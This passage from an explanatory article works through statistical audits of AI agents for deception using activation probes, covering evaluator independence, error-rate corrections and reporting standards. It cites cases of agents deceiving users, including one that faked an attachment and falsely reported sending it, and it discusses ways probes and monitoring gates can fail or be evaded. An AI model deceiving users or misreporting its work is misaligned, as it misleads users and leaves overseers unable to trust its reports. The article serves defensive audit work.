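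The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and they say each return substantially deepened their understanding. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to one that had helped direct hundreds of others. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and one helped them examine 18.8 million further entries from the storage system the agents had used as a message board.

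Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries failed. Deeper access doesn't always help this much. Other work they cite found that deception probes were only slightly better than methods that use only the text. An embedded evaluator can save days by asking a colleague about small details an audit depends on, such as which token marks the end of a turn.

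Embedded evaluators may come to share the company's outlook, or avoid findings that could end their access. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when someone other than the client chose and paid them. An evaluator could work inside an AI company under the same conditions, with a fixed term and a salary from an outside fund.

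Probe audits may be able to combine access with independence. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection test, access to one hidden layer gave the auditor most of the benefit of full access, and an enclave can provide that without the auditor working in the developer's office. Embedded evaluators are better placed to investigate unexpected results, check how the developer trained its model and find out which probes it rejected. A second auditor, selected and paid by someone else, could then test the main findings on its own cases. The embedded team should explain the conversation format to the second auditor but not share its contrast set, so that the two probes' errors stay as independent as possible.

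## One audit worked through under both arrangements

The audit in this section is invented, as are any numbers without a named source. An auditor wants to know whether an AI agent deceives its users in more than 1% of transcripts. Each transcript records one task, including the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the agent's final report to the user. The auditor counts materially misleading reports as deceptive, as Zhang and colleagues do. In one of their tasks, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent honestly reported the problem to the user. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it under the original filename, and deceptively reported that it had sent the label.

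A 1% limit is strict, but some models might meet it. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to look for deception in tasks designed to put agents under pressure. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 for Claude Opus 5.

A probe scores 3,000 transcripts at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate and flags 34. If every transcript were honest, it would still flag about 30. The auditor and the developer have agreed that the model passes if the upper 95% confidence limit on its deception rate is below 1%.

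### From 34 flags to a deception rate

Some flags are correct and others are false alarms, so

flag rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction from the first section:

true rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for errors in medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. The flag rate here is 34/3,000, or 1.13%. Its upper limit is

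1.13% + 1.645 × √(0.0113 × 0.9887 / 3,000) = 1.45%

Putting 1.45% into the formula gives the upper limit on the true rate. The result depends heavily on the TPR:

| TPR | Estimated deception rate | Upper limit | Most flags that still pass | Chance that a fully honest model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.14% | 0.5% | 47 | Over 99% |
| 57% | 0.24% | 0.8% | 36 | 88% |
| 19% | 0.74% | 2.5% | 26 | 27% |

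With the same 34 flags, the model passes if the TPR is 95% or 57% and fails if it is 19%. An exact calculation gives slightly higher limits (0.5%, 0.9% and 2.8%) but the same verdicts. So whoever chooses the cases used to measure the TPR can decide the result without changing the probe or the threshold.

A model can fail even if it deceives users less than 1% of the time. With a TPR of 19%, a model passes only if it gets 26 flags or fewer. A fully honest model would be expected to get 30 by chance, so it would usually fail. Giving an honest model an 80% chance of passing would take about 19,000 transcripts. The agreed rule should therefore allow a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the deception rate could be above or below 1%.

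The 57% and 19% are detection rates from Zhang and colleagues' falsification probe. They are only a rough guide to what an auditor would find, because the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts that Gemini had produced.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the FPR is known, that the transcripts are independent, and that the TPR on the test cases also applies to the audited transcripts.

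A small error in the estimated FPR can account for every flag. In 2020, researchers in Santa Clara, California, found 50 positives among 3,330 people tested for Covid-19 antibodies. The test had given 2 false positives on 401 known negative samples, an FPR of about 0.5%. But Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, points out that these data also fit an FPR of 1.5%, which alone would produce about 50 false positives. He concluded that the true infection rate in two such Californian studies could be anywhere from 0% to 2%.

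The invented audit has the same weakness. If the 1% FPR came from 10 flags on 1,000 honest transcripts, a formula in Edwards and colleagues' review that allows for this error raises the three upper limits to 0.8%, 1.3% and 4.1%. The model would then fail at a TPR of 57%.

The rank rule also usually keeps the true FPR below the agreed budget. If the true FPR were 0.5%, only 15 flags would be expected by chance, and the upper limit would be about 1.0% even with a TPR of 95%. Overstating the FPR makes a model look safer, because the formula then treats correct flags as false alarms.

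Repeated tasks weaken the evidence too. Suppose the 3,000 transcripts came from 300 tasks that the agent attempted ten times each, and the correlation between flags on the same task was 0.2. The variance of the flag rate would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the upper limit at a TPR of 57% would rise from 0.8% to 1.2%. The auditor can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single transcripts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole scientific papers when it compared several reviews of each one.

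The third assumption is the hardest to check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a measured error rate on another model means assuming the detector behaves the same way on both. Confounder tests by von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a TPR may not carry over between kinds of lie either.

### Why zero flags would be a warning

If the probe flagged nothing, that would be strong evidence that it was broken. A working probe with an FPR of 1% would flag none of 3,000 honest transcripts only about once in 12 trillion audits. With no flags and a TPR of 95%, the formula gives an impossible deception rate of −1.1%. Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. An audit that did so here would report a deception rate of zero, which a reader might take as excellent news even though the probe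 was broken.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case of a silent check. An automated gate on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. An AI judge also scored the conversations for quality, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed all 125.

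An auditor who sees zero flags should run known honest and known deceptive transcripts through the same system. If about 1% of the honest ones should be flagged but none are, the likely faults are a threshold on the wrong scale, a hook that reads the wrong token or layer, or a model running in the wrong form. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that quantization and wrong chat templates can change a model's behaviour in ways that don't show up in overall results.

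If the probe works on the known cases, the problem is probably in the audited transcripts. Someone may have removed the flagged ones before counting, or the transcripts may be much calmer than the ones used to set the threshold. Training could also have taught the model to keep its scores low. The same checks are warranted when the count is low but above zero. If 30 flags are expected, 17 or fewer would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the plan could require an investigation whenever the count is 17 or lower.

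### The developer's package

In the first version of the audit, the developer supplies a probe, its training data and a threshold. It also selects 3,000 transcripts from its logs, runs the probe and reports 34 flags. The stated TPR is 95%, because the probe caught 190 of 200 runs in which the developer had instructed the model to lie. The model passes on those figures, with an upper limit of 0.5%.

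The auditor then tests the probe on 100 known positives. To collect them, the auditor gives the agent tasks with failing tools and keeps the runs in which the final report contradicts the log. The probe catches 19 of the 100, and the upper limit rises to 2.5%.

The developer could object that failing tools are only one source of deception. That is a fair point, since the right TPR depends on what kinds of deception the 3,000 transcripts contain. But for the model to pass, at least 36% of the deceptive transcripts would have to resemble instructed lies. This seems unlikely if nobody told the agent to lie in them. The auditor could write:

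> The developer's probe flagged 34 of 3,000 transcripts (1.1%). We would expect about 30 flags if none were deceptive. If the probe detects 95% of deceptive transcripts, as the developer states, the deception rate is below 0.5%. In our test, the probe detected only 19 of 100 deceptive transcripts, which raises the limit to 2.5%. The result is therefore inconclusive. The developer selected the transcripts and ran the probe, and we could not confirm the false positive rate or which version of the model it used.

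### The auditor's own probe

In the second version, the auditor builds a contrast set from tasks with failing tools and runs everything in an enclave, where the agent completes 3,000 new tasks written by the auditor. The auditor's probe also flags 34 transcripts, which keeps the two versions comparable. The probe catches 57 of 100 known positives from kinds of task absent from its training data, and it flags 50 of 5,000 transcripts whose reports match the logs.

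The upper limit is 0.8% if the FPR is exactly 1%, and 0.9% after allowing for error in the FPR, so the model narrowly passes. With 57 detections in 100 cases, however, the true TPR could be as low as 47%, and the limit would then be 1.1%. Error in the TPR has almost no effect in Edwards and colleagues' formula when the estimated rate is close to zero, so the auditor should calculate its effect separately.

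The developer can object to this TPR too. The auditor made both the training pairs and the known positives, so the two sets may share features that deception in ordinary use lacks. Using different kinds of task for each set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

| | Developer's package | Auditor's probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The calculation, how well the training data reproduce the probe, and the TPR on the auditor's cases | The model file, the code, the number of transcripts, the FPR and the TPR |
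| Taken on trust | The FPR, the model version, the choice of transcripts, and that the developer scored all of them | The chip maker and enclave software, that users get the same model, and that the tasks resemble real use |
| Auditor's work | 15 days | 60 days |
| Developer's work | 5 days | 20 days |
| Main expense | Creating known positives | Building the contrast set, legal agreements and code review |

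The auditor's findings could read:

> Our probe flagged 34 of 3,000 transcripts (1.1%), and we would expect about 30 flags from false positives alone. It caught 57 of 100 known deceptive transcripts. We estimate that the model deceives users in 0.2% of tasks like these, with an upper bound of 0.9%, so it meets the agreed 1% limit. The margin is narrow, because the upper bound rises to 1.1% if the probe's true detection rate is 47%, the lowest value consistent with our test. We wrote the tasks ourselves, and they may differ from ordinary use.

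### Both probes on the same transcripts

A divided audit can use both probes. The developer gives the auditor access to its usage log, and the auditor picks 3,000 transcripts at random. The developer runs both probes on them, with thresholds set by a rule the two sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor measures both probes' true positive rates on the same 100 known positives, and people read the transcripts on which the probes disagree. The second probe will add little if its errors are highly correlated with the first one's.

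Each probe again flags 34 transcripts:

| | Auditor's probe flags | Auditor's probe doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's probe flags | 12, of which 2 are deceptive | 22, of which none are deceptive |
| Developer's probe doesn't flag | 22, of which 4 are deceptive | 2,944, with none deceptive among 400 read |

The readers check the 44 disagreements, the 12 joint flags and 400 randomly chosen transcripts that neither probe flagged. They check cases where the probes agree because two tests can agree and both be wrong, as the US medical regulator, the FDA, warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's TPR or FPR by checking only the disagreements. A research review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also says that this practice is typically not recommended.

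Once people have read the flags, the estimate no longer needs the FPR:

true rate = confirmed deceptive transcripts / (TPR × transcripts scored)

The auditor's probe found six deceptive transcripts, so the estimated rate of deceptive transcripts is 6 / (0.57 × 3,000), or 0.35%, with an upper limit of 0.7%. The developer's probe found two, and 2 / (0.19 × 3,000) is also 0.35%. Real results will rarely match this closely, but a large gap would suggest that at least one of the TPRs is wrong.

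The unflagged sample gives a second limit that doesn't depend on either TPR. None of the 400 sampled transcripts was deceptive, so at most 0.75% of the unflagged transcripts are deceptive, at 95% confidence. Adding the six confirmed cases gives an upper limit of 0.93% for all 3,000 transcripts. The limit for the model's work in general would be slightly higher.

Even if people can recognise deception by reading, the probes help them find more of it in the same number of transcripts. About one in nine flagged transcripts is deceptive, compared with about one in 290 overall if the 0.35% estimate is right. At that overall rate, a random sample of 456 transcripts would have about an 80% chance of including at least one deceptive case, and a single case would push the upper limit just above 1%.

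But human readers make mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, and most of their disagreements were real defects that one had missed. If the readers in the invented audit recognised only two thirds of the deceptive transcripts, the 0.93% limit would rise to 1.4%. Each transcript should therefore have two readers who don't know which probe flagged it. At 15 minutes per transcript, the two readers would need a combined 228 hours for all 456. The divided audit may cost as much as the auditor's own run, with the money going to readers instead of the enclave.

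Its findings could read:

> The two probes together flagged 56 of 3,000 transcripts, and our readers judged six of these deceptive. They found no deception in a random sample of 400 unflagged transcripts. The deception rate in these 3,000 transcripts is therefore below 0.93%, provided the readers recognised every deceptive transcript they saw. An estimate based on our own probe's detection rate gives an upper limit of 0.7%. We selected the transcripts from a log that the developer told us was complete. The developer ran both probes, and we could not independently confirm the model version.

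### What the report must disclose

Existing guides to AI evaluation don't fully cover this kind of audit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating the claim, the system tested and the checks on the result, but leaves open how to evaluate claims about misalignment or a model's tendencies. NAAIMES excludes tests of tendencies from its guide. The FDA's advice on medical tests helps here, because medical testing also involves looking for a rare condition with an imperfect detector.

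Any report of a deception rate based on a probe should include:

- the definition of deception and the unit counted, such as a turn or a transcript
- who chose the contrast set, layer, threshold and transcripts, and who ran the code
- the model version and settings, and how the auditor confirmed them
- how many transcripts the team planned to score, how many it scored, and why it left any out
- the number of flags and the number expected by chance
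- the TPR and FPR as counts as well as percentages, with the source of the cases behind them
- the formula, the estimate, its upper limit and the sources of error it includes
- the number of undecided cases and how they affect the result
- other probes tried, earlier model versions tested and any audits left unreported
- who paid, who saw the results before publication, and what the developer removed
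- what the auditor could not check

Undecided cases can affect an audit's result more than flagged ones. The FDA advises against discarding them and suggests calculating the result twice, first counting them all as positive and then all as negative. Zhang and colleagues' judge found deception in 7 of the 405 GPT-6 Astra runs it could decide, or 1.7%, and reached no decision on another 72. Counting those 72 as honest gives a rate of 1.5%, and counting them as deceptive gives 16.6%.

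*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework for AI tests, includes questions about unreported tests of earlier versions and about when each audience received the results. Without these questions, a developer could commission several audits and publish only the one its model passed.

The auditor should write the findings paragraph before the run, with blanks for the numbers. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators review and approve a draft report before they start working with the model. A draft with separate wording for "passes", "fails" and "inconclusive" makes it harder for either side to soften the conclusion afterwards.

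Some details may have to stay private, such as a contrast set the auditor plans to use again. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and publish a statement from it. An auditor could do the same by giving its contrast set to a second auditor, who would check whether the pairs separate deception from other kinds of failure.
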